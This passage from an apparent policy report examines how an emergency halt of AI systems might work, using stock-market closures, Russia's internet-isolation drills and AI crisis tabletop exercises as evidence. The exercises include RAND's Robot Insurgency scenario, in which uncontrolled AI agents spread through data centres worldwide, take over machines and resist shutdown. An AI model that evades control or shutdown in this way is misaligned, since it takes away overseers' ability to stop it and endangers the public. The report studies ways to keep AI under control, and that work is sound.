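7. **Staged reopening.** The clearing house sends low-value test transactions to a few important partners, first on a test system and then on the real one outside trading hours. If the results match, it reconnects more firms and watches them closely. It keeps a plan for going back a step if something fails.

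The dispute about when the group should meet is hard to settle because waiting for more facts leaves fewer options. One solution would be a short early call with a fixed time for the next one. The wide disagreement in 2018 over suspending services is more serious, because meeting earlier would not resolve it. Firms need to agree in advance on what would justify a suspension.

The final stage can also be slow because each client decides for itself whether to reconnect, and many will insist on a live conversation with the affected firm first. The G7 guidance recommends sharing evidence through industry groups to reduce the delay, although this does not replace these conversations.

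Under the G7 guidance, a firm's security staff may disconnect on their own initiative in an urgent case, but the managers responsible for the business normally decide whether to reconnect. This is sensible when a few minutes' delay could spread the damage and restarting at the wrong time could repeat it. An AI halt could use the same arrangement, though the public would also have an interest in the restart and might not want to leave that decision to the companies that profit from restarting.

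### The closures of 2001 and 2012

On 11 September 2001, hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center before the stock market's usual opening. The exchanges delayed the opening and then cancelled it. They stayed closed until Monday 17 September, the longest closure since 1933. The New York Stock Exchange's building was largely intact, but rescue crews were working nearby and many brokers had lost their offices or telephone lines. The exchanges, the SEC and the large firms agreed to wait until enough brokers could connect, and tested the connections over the weekend. On Monday the systems handled record volume. Share prices fell by about 7 percent, but the aim had been to let people trade at whatever prices they chose.

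Bond trading had resumed on Thursday 13 September, before all settlement arrangements had recovered. Failed deliveries of US government bonds rose from about $2 billion a day before the attacks to about $190 billion a day in the following week. Central bank support kept this from becoming much worse. The Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion on 12 September alone. This is a good reason to check settlement as well as trading before a restart, a stage that Quantum Dawn 2 apparently did not reach.

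Hurricane Sandy gave the authorities more warning. On Sunday 28 October 2012, the New York Stock Exchange announced that it would close its trading floor and trade electronically the next day. Brokers worried about their employees' safety and about relying on a backup plan that many had not tested. By that night the plan had changed, and all American stock exchanges closed on Monday and Tuesday and reopened on Wednesday.

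The exchange had a backup, but it was little use without the brokers. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges to test their recovery plans together with important members. On 25 October 2025, exchanges, clearing agencies and others ran simulated trading days from backup sites, as PostTrade 360 reported. These annual tests are better evidence than Quantum Dawn that the technology would work, because firms send test orders through real backup systems.

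Both real closures also differed from the exercises in that everyone could see the cause. In a cyberattack, firms might argue for hours about whether the problem was serious enough to justify closing. The argument could last even longer for an AI halt based on secret or highly technical evidence.

### What an AI halt could borrow

The most useful feature of market closures to copy is that a known authority orders them. A broker who hears that the New York Stock Exchange has closed knows that the exchange had the right to close and can confirm the news in seconds. A government could give a named official similar authority to halt AI systems, and an exercise could test whether cloud companies and their customers recognised the official's orders.

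Planners could also borrow the practice of setting conditions for reopening in advance. After a halt, AI companies could first restart a few services under close observation, perhaps those used by hospitals before those used by advertisers. The test for restarting would be much harder to write than it is for markets. A clearing house can show that its records match the brokers' exactly, but no comparable check proves that an AI model is safe. Experts could therefore disagree about the evidence for weeks while the pressure to restart grew.

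Markets are also easier to stop than AI systems. A few dozen exchanges and trading platforms handle most American share trading, and nearly all of the trades pass through DTCC. If those venues close, a broker has almost nowhere to trade, but a company with its own copy of an AI model can keep running it on its own machines after the big cloud providers switch theirs off. The stock market closes every night and weekend, so its staff are used to stopping and restarting it, whereas many AI services are meant to run all the time.

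The legal basis for a halt is another weak point for AI. The SEC's power to suspend trading is specific and has a time limit. Without an equally specific power over AI, a government might have to rely on companies to cooperate. Cooperation has worked in finance under favourable conditions. Most bonds do not trade on an exchange, so during Hurricane Sandy SIFMA could only recommend that dealers stop trading, and they largely did. A dealer gains little by staying open when there is nobody to trade with, whereas an AI company that kept running while its rivals paused could gain many customers.

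## Russia's tests of disconnecting its internet from the world

Russia has rehearsed a deliberate shutdown on networks that people were using. Since 2019 its government has held exercises in which telecoms companies practise running the country's part of the internet without the rest of the world. One exercise, in December 2024, cut people in the North Caucasus off from foreign websites for about a day. Nobody had asked these residents for their consent, whereas brokers largely accept deliberate closures of a stock exchange.

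The official aim of the tests is to keep Russia's internet working if other countries attack it or cut it off. The lawmaker Leonid Levin said the network should be reliable enough to survive "a massive hacker attack" (Lindenau, 2019). Thousands of Russians protested against the plan in March 2019, and free-speech activists expected it to bring more surveillance. Protecting the network and controlling what people read require much the same equipment, so the drills could serve either purpose.

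### How the government can separate the network

The internet consists of separately run networks. Russia has more than 5,000 of them, according to the Internet Society's *Russia’s ‘Sovereign Internet’ Law*. Routing means choosing a path for data across these networks. If a cable from Moscow to Frankfurt fails, data can usually take another path. A domain name is the readable name of a site, such as hrw.org, and the domain name system (DNS) looks up the numerical address behind it. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the top level of the DNS.

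A government that wants to isolate its internet therefore has to control the paths and replace the address book. Russia's "sovereign internet law", a set of amendments that mostly took effect on 1 November 2019, covers both. Epifanova (2020), in *Deciphering Russia’s “Sovereign Internet Law”*, divides it into three parts:

- **Filtering equipment.** Internet providers must install state-supplied devices, known by the Russian initials TSPU, that inspect passing data and can slow, block or redirect it.
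- **Central control of routing.** In a "threat", the communications regulator Roskomnadzor can tell operators which paths to use and forbid routes through other countries.
- **A national DNS.** Russia keeps its own copy of the address book, so that Russian sites can still be found if the global system is out of reach.

Epifanova noted that Iran cut off most of its internet in November 2019 through a few state-controlled providers. A shutdown was harder in Russia, which had more than 40 providers on its borders and no large choke points. The filters have since made one easier because they work inside the providers' own networks. Roskomnadzor's head said in August 2023 that they covered all mobile, broadband and cross-border connections, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025). People who repeatedly break the rules on the filters can face up to three years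 in prison.

The Russian government's *Об утверждении Правил централизованного управления сетью связи общего пользования* (2025) set new rules for central control of the public communications network, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Each operator must name a responsible person and supply a telephone number and email address. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, can send orders by any method that confirms receipt, including a phone call. Each order has a deadline, and an operator that cannot carry out the order must notify Roskomnadzor. Officials can simulate an order's effects before they send it. An emergency AI halt would need similar arrangements, including a way for the night shift at a cloud company to report that a system would not stop.

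### The drills from 2019 to 2024

Meduza's *Internet isolation exercises to take place in Russia* (2019) reported that the government decided in October 2019 to hold an exercise at least once a year. Required participants include government bodies, telecoms operators, online services and owners of cross-border cables, according to a digest by the law firm Pepeliaev Group.

| Date | Where | Length | Official account | What outsiders noticed |
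|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Specially designated networks | Several days | Authorities and operators were ready | No confirmed disconnection |
| June to July 2021 | Networks of the main national operators | One month | Provisionally successful | No disruption |
| July 2023 | Apparently nationwide | A few hours | Successful | Railway and freight outages, cause disputed |
| December 2024 | Dagestan, and reportedly Chechnya and Ingushetia | About 24 hours | A test of readiness | Foreign and some Russian services out of reach |

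In autumn 2019, before the first drill, the authorities tested the filters in the Urals by switching them on for short periods. Five providers reported slowdowns, poor signals or temporary outages, and at least three reported no trouble, according to The Moscow Times' *Glitches Mar Russia’s Internet Isolation Test* (2020). One provider could not block Telegram, a messaging app that a court had banned. The providers described these faults in reports to the government, which are more credible than a press release.

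After the December 2019 drill, the communications ministry said that authorities and operators could respond effectively to threats. But its own slides showed that a simulated intruder had succeeded in 62.5 percent of attacks through one telephone signalling protocol and 50 percent through another, as The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Internet Is Ready for Isolation, Officials Say After Partial Shutdown* (2019) reported. Those figures measure the security of phone networks, not whether Russia's internet can work when disconnected from the world.

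Russia probably did not disconnect anything that month. The CCDCOE's *Russia's sovereign internet (2019 onward)* describes the country as having "unplugged" its network. But in a press article copied on Rijksoverheid, the Dutch government's website, the internet researcher Leonid Evdokimov said such accounts were probably exaggerated, because no users had reported a disconnection. His view fits better with the ministry's statement that it had used specially designated networks.

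The pandemic prevented the 2020 drill. The next one ran from 15 June to 15 July 2021 and involved the state-run provider Rostelecom and the four big mobile operators. An unnamed industry source told the news site RBC that the drill had tested the ability to physically disconnect Russia's internet, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia ‘Successfully Disconnected’ From World Wide Web in Tests* (2021). Wolff objected in *Russia’s Nonsensical, Impossible Quest to Create Its Own Domestic Internet* that people inside and outside Russia would have noticed a real disconnection of any length. The operators may have only checked that they could disconnect if ordered to.

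The July 2023 drill probably went further. Sources told RBC that the authorities had briefly turned off the "international internet" between a Tuesday and a Wednesday, according to *Russia briefly turned off ‘international’ internet* by RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, also describes a disconnection of a few hours but dates it to Sunday 2 July. In Scientific American's *Russia Is Trying to Leave the Internet and Build Its Own*, Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now, said the test had knocked out the railway system and a major freight system. However, Russian Railways blamed a cyberattack for the failure of its website and app that week, so the drill may not have been the cause.

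### A day without the foreign internet in Dagestan

The best-documented drill began in Dagestan on 6 December 2024 and ended at 16:00 the next day. Elko, a local operator, described it as a Roskomnadzor exercise in cutting off the foreign part of the network, according to newdosh.media's *The regions of the North Caucasus Federal District tested blocking*. NetBlocks, which measures internet access from outside, recorded a disruption of nearly 24 hours, according to The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’*.

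People in Dagestan could not open foreign websites and apps. According to Tom's Guide's *Russia disrupts internet connection across several regions*, users in Chechnya and Ingushetia reported losing YouTube, Google and some Russian services, including the search company Yandex. Virtual private networks (VPNs), which normally get around blocks, did not help.

Roskomnadzor confirmed the exercise. It said the test was meant to check that Russia's infrastructure could keep "key foreign and Russian services" available under deliberate outside pressure, as www1.ru's *Роскомнадзор* (2024) reported. If Yandex was meant to be one of those services, part of the test failed, but Roskomnadzor did not publish results that would confirm this.

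The problems with Telegram are weaker evidence of the drill's effects, because residents had complained about the app since late October. In March 2025, a Dagestani minister acknowledged that the authorities had blocked it. Local people said they had been without it for months, according to Caucasian Knot's *Telegram blocking announcement surprises residents of Dagestan and Chechnya* (2025). Anyone running a shutdown drill should first record what is already broken, or they may blame the drill for older faults.

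Larger outages followed on 14 and 15 January 2025. Global Voices' *Shutting down the net* (2025) says they affected more users than any earlier "demo" shutdown. The regulator had acknowledged the Dagestan exercise, but this description of the January outages is harder to confirm.

### Shutdowns that were not drills

The annual requirement suggests that drills have continued. But the authorities imposed most of the shutdowns that Russians have noticed since spring 2025 because they wanted the connection off at the time, usually for security reasons, and not to test whether the country could cope.

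Before the Victory Day parade in May 2025, the state emergency system sent text messages warning of mobile internet restrictions from 5 to 9 May, according to the Internet Society (2025). The monitoring project Na Svyazi then counted 662 shutdowns in June and 2,099 in July (about 68 a day), according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). Officials said Ukrainian drones used mobile networks to navigate. The claim is plausible because cutting mobile data can throw such drones off course and interrupt their video, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025).

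In 2025 the authorities introduced a "whitelist" of sites that stay available on phones during a shutdown, to soften its effects. It includes government sites, banks, online shops and Russian social media. Human Rights Watch had reported earlier that the filters could block everything outside such a list, though its interviewees said the authorities were not yet using that function.

Moscow had largely avoided long outages until March 2026, when one lasted into a second week and affected at least 23 districts. Even members of parliament had trouble connecting, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Muscovites face second week without online access* (2026). In June, mobile operators warned customers in the capital that only whitelisted services would work, while the digital ministry denied a shutdown, according to CNews' *Москву отключили от мобильного интернета?* (2026). The authorities handled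 the restrictions of 27 to 29 October better. They announced the dates and said that calls, Wi-Fi and whitelisted sites would keep working, according to Antoniuk's *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (2026).

Shutdowns may also be becoming more centralised. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that the VPN company Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, including some that hit several operators or regions at once. Amnezia sells a way around the blocks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its count can't be compared with Na Svyazi's and doesn't show that shutdowns have become rarer.

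Outsiders often cannot tell a drill from a fault or a security measure. When people in Moscow and St Petersburg lost connections on the morning of 23 November 2026, the cause was unknown, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026). During an AI halt, similar confusion could lead a company to restart a system it believed had merely crashed.

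### Hidden dependencies

Blocking foreign websites predictably cuts people off from YouTube, but Human Rights Watch reports that experiments with the filters have also interrupted bank transactions, taxi apps and Russian state websites.

A Russian website can fail in this way even if its main server is in Moscow. Suppose a bank's login page loads a program from an American company to check that the visitor is human. If Russia cuts its foreign connections, the page opens but the check never finishes, and the customer can't log in. The bank's staff may not know about the program if an outside contractor added it years ago. Phone apps may also depend on foreign maps or notification services.

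The filters can also affect sites they were not meant to target. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor slowed down Twitter using a rule that caught any address containing "t.co", the domain Twitter used for short links, including reddit.com and microsoft.com. Krapiva said that the attempt had also blocked Kremlin websites.

The most serious unplanned effect has been to disrupt air-raid warnings. Officials cut mobile internet to hinder drones, but this can also stop phones from receiving drone warnings through Telegram and emergency apps. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* that some warnings arrived after the strike or not at all. Some regions had also chosen not to sound their sirens, so the shutdown removed the warning channel residents relied on most.

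### What officials and companies changed

In March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian government told state websites to use DNS servers in Russia and to remove code loaded from abroad. Epifanova still did not think Russia was ready to rely on its own DNS alone, according to Fortune (2022). Foreign companies also reduced their ties with Russia. The number of foreign networks exchanging traffic directly with Russian ones fell from 3,333 to 2,329 by July 2022, according to the Internet Society.

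Muscovites adapted to the shutdowns by going back to cash and paper maps, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026), and some state companies returned to landlines, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026). Mobile traffic fell by as much as 40 percent in some regions in the first half of 2026, according to CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026). People can evidently cope for a while, but the fall suggests that many have given up on mobile internet because they can no longer trust it.

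Moving services into Russia made them less vulnerable to disconnection from the global internet but more vulnerable to attacks on Russian data centres. In autumn 2026, Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centres in three regions, knocking out almost half of the company's infrastructure. Dozens of large companies that used its cloud and payment services had problems, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia’s “Sovereign Internet” Campaign* (2026). Ukraine had moved important data abroad after Russia's invasion, and the strikes on its own data centres did less damage. On 2 November, President Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10 percent of their capacity to keep the country's IT infrastructure running, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Private Data Centers to Set Aside 10% of Capacity* (2026).

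### Could Russia cut itself off?

The evidence that Russia could cut the whole country off from the global internet is fairly strong. The authorities isolated a region for a day, and an outside group measured the result. The filters are in nearly all providers' networks, and operators have obeyed thousands of orders to stop mobile data. The regulator might miss some connections, such as satellite links or small cross-border lines, but most people would lose access to the internet outside Russia.

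It is much less clear that the country could function afterwards. Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia have about five million people, less than 4 percent of Russia's population, and the rest of the country stayed connected during the test. A bank branch in Dagestan could rely on a head office in Moscow that could still reach its foreign suppliers.

Short tests also miss failures that take time to appear. DNS servers store earlier answers and can keep the top-level record for .ru for up to two days, so in a test lasting a few hours they could direct people to Russian sites without using a replacement for the global system. Security certificates and software licences may keep working for weeks before they need renewal from abroad. A one-afternoon AI halt drill would have a similar weakness, because staff could leave any work that needed the halted system until the next day.

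Preparation can still help. Russia had processed domestic card payments inside the country since 2015, so existing Visa and Mastercard cards kept working in Russian shops after both companies left in March 2022. Executives quoted by RT said many businesspeople had thought the West was unlikely to cut off Russian payments. This is a good argument for preparing for foreign cut-offs, but a weaker one for preparing to lose the whole internet. Epifanova had judged it unrealistic that the United States would remove Russian domains, and ICANN refused a Ukrainian request to remove them in 2022.

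### Central control and the civil-liberties objection

Hidden dependencies would make it hard to decide which services to exempt from an AI halt. Exempting a hospital's AI system achieves little if the halt stops the login service or the outside model that the system uses. An exemption list would therefore need a full test, as a utility's isolation plan does, perhaps by cutting off everything not on the list at a few volunteer sites.

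A government could enforce a halt more easily if it had a few central control points, such as remote switches at the largest cloud companies. But attackers would target those switches, and a fault in one could stop services by accident. In August 2026 a fault at Rostelecom briefly disrupted major Russian websites and banking apps, according to CNews' *Рунет пережил тотальный сбой. Причиной были неполадки в «Ростелекоме»* (2026). Later that month, Sostav's *Устойчивость Рунета достигла максимума за десятилетие* (2026) reported that the Russian network's dependence on its largest operator had fallen to 4.7 percent. A network can thus look robust on this measure even when one company's failure can still interrupt services that millions of people use.

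The main objection to such controls is that governments will use them for other purposes. The first use of the filters that Russia acknowledged was to slow Twitter, 16 months after the law took effect. Since February 2022 the authorities have blocked at least 418 news sites, according to Human Rights Watch, and have shut down the internet around protests and elections. The filters also let Roskomnadzor block sites without listing them publicly, so people may not know there is a decision to challenge. The current decree even counts access to banned information and attempts to get around a block as threats to the network.

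Many people now use AI to find information and to write, so an official who could switch off particular services could also silence a newspaper or an opposition party that depended on them. Supporters of an AI halt could answer, with some justification, that stopping dangerous software is much narrower than censoring a country's internet, and that a government without a precise control might do something cruder in an emergency, such as cutting power to entire data centres. But the promise of reliability that came with Russia's law did little to limit its use. An AI halt power would need a narrow scope and a time limit, like the SEC's power to suspend trading, and a public record of every use, including drills.

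## Tabletop exercises about AI crises

Rehearsals of crises caused by AI are newer than the large cyber exercises and much smaller. Most involve no more than a few dozen people, who spend a day or less talking through an invented emergency. RAND, an American research organisation, has probably run more of them than anyone else. It has held hundreds of simulations, according to its paper *"Day After" AGI Games*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, a RAND researcher, says the aim is to prepare for AI crises, not to predict them.

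### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's most relevant scenario to an emergency AI halt is Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions designed for 10 to 16 players, who did not need to prepare. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's senior security advisers. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the group had to recommend what the president should do.

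In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power utilities across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) and that no one controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

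Fifty people took part, with 11 to 14 in each session. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth session had only officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The fourth is therefore a better guide to how a real committee might behave, but the report mostly combines the sessions' results.

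RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both long-time funders of research on catastrophic AI risks. RAND says donors do not influence its findings. The choice of scenario probably shaped the results more than the donors did, because the researchers deliberately emphasised loss of control over AI.

### Why the players needed to know who did it

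In every session the players argued about who had carried out the attack. They favoured very different responses to each suspect.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome member |
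| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Necessary partner |

A president could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help search the world's data centres for rogue software. The players were also reluctant to wait for proof because they feared further attacks. The uncertainty made them more willing to take aggressive or disruptive steps.

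The designers had withheld the attacker's identity and asked the players to deal with the uncertainty, so it isn't surprising that attribution came up. The more useful finding is that the preferred responses were incompatible, so a wrong guess could do serious harm. An announcement in the second turn then settled the question. A real government might wait much longer than a week for an answer, and some officials might not believe it.

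The case for an AI halt would also depend on who was behind the attack. Stopping the computers that uncontrolled agents ran on might end an attack by them, but if China were responsible, a general halt would mainly weaken the defenders. In all four sessions, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They considered these "no-regret" options. That seems too generous for data centres, since isolating one could cut off a hospital that relied on it.

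### The missing shutdown plan

Players in all four sessions wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they doubted the government could do it. They wanted a way to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down without stopping everything else. They believed the United States had neither thought this through nor built the means to do it.

Players first had to decide what to unplug. Without a list of the most vulnerable systems, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Its categories, such as energy and health care, are too broad for an official to work out which pumping station to call. The players also expected to need help from the companies that make and run the machines, including foreign manufacturers, because many robots are imported. Some suggested building physical off switches into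 the machines, since an infected robot might ignore a command sent over the network. In two sessions, players raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed putting such switches into many products.

These players knew of no plan, but the people most likely to know about a shutdown plan for infrastructure may have been absent. Smith and colleagues say their official players came from the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. They do not name Homeland Security, which includes CISA, or the Department of Energy. Still, later research is consistent with there being no plan. According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), US officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system at short notice.

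Peter Huang, a participant in another simulation, similarly complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for the events it presented, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). The institute, a think tank, ran the simulation on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Players represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. Huang also thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that covered every possible threat. That is a reason to prepare steps that many scenarios share, such as reaching the right person at a cloud company at night. The institute's account does not describe what the teams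 decided, so it adds little evidence about how officials would act.

The players in Robot Insurgency spent much of their discussion on machines that the agents had taken over, rather than on the agents themselves. Switching off a hijacked delivery robot protects the people near it, but the agent controlling it can keep running in a data centre on another continent. The players' ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronic equipment over a wide area. They also asked what social and economic harm their emergency measures would do. Operators of the affected systems could have helped answer that question, but Smith and colleagues list none among the players.

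RAND intends to hold further runs and may give players prepared plans to criticise. That would be a harder test, because agreeing that a plan is needed is easier than agreeing on its contents.

### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Three European sessions dealt with a less extreme crisis, in which criminals were using an AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The model, FlowGPT, was fictional, and the government in the scenario had publicly backed and funded its developer.

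The officials had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing when they could have been responding. A threshold could require the cabinet to meet if attacks using one AI model stop essential services in two sectors within 24 hours. Any such numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but officials can argue about them before a crisis.

A threshold would not remove all disagreement, as the dispute over how to rate the attack in Cyber Storm IX showed. A rule based on a count, such as the number of hospitals affected, should be easier to apply than one based on words like "significant". Officials would still need to establish that a particular model was involved, which may take longer than counting hospitals.

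The officials also had no reliable way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. The developer had an interest in making the model look safe. The government had its own reason to avoid acting against the company, since doing so would mean admitting that it had backed the wrong product. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. A government could, for instance, make a grant conditional on access to test results.

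The officials concluded that governments need independent experts who can evaluate AI models. This conclusion suits the UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisers, because it does this kind of work. The conclusion is still convincing, particularly for a halt, because a minister who relies on the company causing a danger to report it may find out too late.

In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety restrictions. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. The government could press FlowGPT's developer to restrict its service, but nobody could recall copies of the rival model from thousands of private computers. If the government had halted FlowGPT at that point, lawful users would have lost it while the criminals switched to the rival model.

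All three groups faced the same scenario, so their agreement does not show that these would be the main problems in a different crisis. But the participants were senior officials, closer than most of RAND's American players to the people who would have to make the decisions in a real crisis. The most practical lesson may be that the officials found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence.

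### Exercises with AI companies

CISA brought AI companies into an exercise earlier than any of these. On 13 June 2024, it held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours working through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that they met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and that CISA did not disclose the details of the incident.

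CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* had two exercises. The first focused on how companies and agencies would share information. The second, held in San Francisco in September 2024, simulated an incident in financial services. CISA used both to write its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025.

The playbook, which is entirely voluntary, sets out what a company might tell CISA about an AI-related cyber incident and what CISA would do with the information. It could help officials learn that a model was behaving dangerously, but it does not cover how a company should respond to an order to stop the model. It also predates today's AI agents, which can carry out long attacks with little human help.

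CISA's role in AI emergencies is uncertain. The White House left the agency out of its new AI task force, and experts warned that this could hinder the task force's work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). If the task force had to organise a halt, it might lack the contacts that CISA has built through Cyber Storm.

The US Army ran a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 with 14 senior executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In the scenario, an enemy used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond, and the executives had to identify AI tools that would help. The commander of Army Cyber Command took away 19 points for improvement, none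 of them a specific product, but the Army did not list them. The exercise focused on how to use more AI in an emergency. Because companies that sell AI took part, the group was unlikely to spend much time on how the Army would manage without it.

*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 game about a conflict over Taiwan, hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. As in the Army exercise, people used AI as a weapon, which makes attribution simpler than in Robot Insurgency and a general halt less useful.

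AI companies also hold their own exercises. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. The planning Curi describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. There is no public information on whether the companies have also practised switching off their models, which would be more useful to know because their engineers would have to carry out much of a halt.

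### How far the scenarios can be trusted

The damage in these scenarios is invented, as are the drone attacks in GridEx. Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that the AI companies' planning repeats a thirty-year-old script about cyber catastrophes, and that the news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat. This is a fair warning about how people use the exercises, but it does less to weaken the finding that shutdown plans are missing, because those plans would also be useful in a much smaller incident.

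The published exercises also cover few of the possible crises. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts loss-of-control scenarios into eight types, according to whether the AI capability is concentrated or widely spread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Robot Insurgency involves a widely spread capability that causes tangible harm, which may be the hardest kind to stop. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power in a milder case, when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify. The simulation at the Johns Hopkins symposium came closer to this case, since the trouble began at a single laboratory.

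In some AI crises, a halt would hardly help. RAND's *Viral Uplift* scenario begins with the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that the highest priority of the 119 participants, across ten sessions, was better biological surveillance and early warning. Switching off the AI model would not stop the virus from spreading, although it might prevent someone from designing another.

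Few of these exercises included the people who run essential services. This is a growing weakness because, as *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues, AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American infrastructure faster than operators can protect against the risks. A cabinet secretary can decide in two hours that a port should stop using AI, but the port's shift manager is more likely to know that this would also stop the cranes.

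The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter AI regulation, held an exercise about AI threats to emergency services. Participants included public safety agencies and their national associations, according to the center's *CAIP convenes tabletop exercise on AI threats to emergency response*. The center's director called the discussions a wake-up call for government. The scenarios used AI tools that were already available, which probably made it easier for emergency staff to say what they would do.

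### Whether anyone has rehearsed a halt

No publicly documented exercise has rehearsed an emergency AI halt. The players in Robot Insurgency came closest to discussing one, but they only recommended shutdowns to a fictional president. Nobody drafted an order or sent it to a cloud company, no company had to decide whether to obey, and nobody had to choose when to switch the systems back on.

The exercise that comes closest to practising work without AI is *AI Interrupted*, a free online tabletop for businesses and public bodies in several sectors. The Global Resilience Federation, a non-profit group that helps organisations prepare for disruption, scheduled three-hour sessions for 2 April and 24 June 2026. Participants were to identify where they depended on AI and test their "minimum viable service levels", according to the federation's *AI Interrupted* (2026). A minimum viable service level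 is the least an organisation must keep providing. A hospital might decide that it can delay routine letters for a week but must sort emergency patients within minutes.

That would be a useful part of preparing for a halt, but the scenario dealt with the misuse and failure of AI more broadly and did not involve a government order. The federation has not published results, so it is unclear whether participants found any service that would fail without AI.

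Governments may have held secret exercises that went further, but the public record gives little reason to expect many. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information and found particularly clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios in spring 2025. The purpose was to explore how AI might develop and what this could mean for security, which is a much earlier stage of preparation than practising a shutdown.

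## How well operators and governments coordinate

Nobody has publicly rehearsed an emergency AI halt, so the best evidence on how governments and companies would coordinate one comes from other exercises and real outages. In these cases, organisations usually repaired their own systems well, and competitors often helped each other. Organisations did worse when they needed a decision, a spare part or information from somebody they rarely dealt with.

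### Whose power comes back first

A utility has to restart a blacked-out grid in small steps, so it cannot simply reconnect its most important customers first and instead follows the order in its restoration plan. Executives at the GridEx VII tabletop exercise found that government requests could conflict with these plans. For instance, the armed forces might want power restored early to a naval base but be unable to tell the utility why.

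Suppose an attack has damaged two lines and the utility has one repair crew. The line to a town with 60,000 customers takes six hours to repair, and the line to the base takes ten.

| Crew starts with | Town waits | Base waits |
|---|---|---|
| The town | 6 hours | 16 hours |
| The base | 16 hours | 10 hours |

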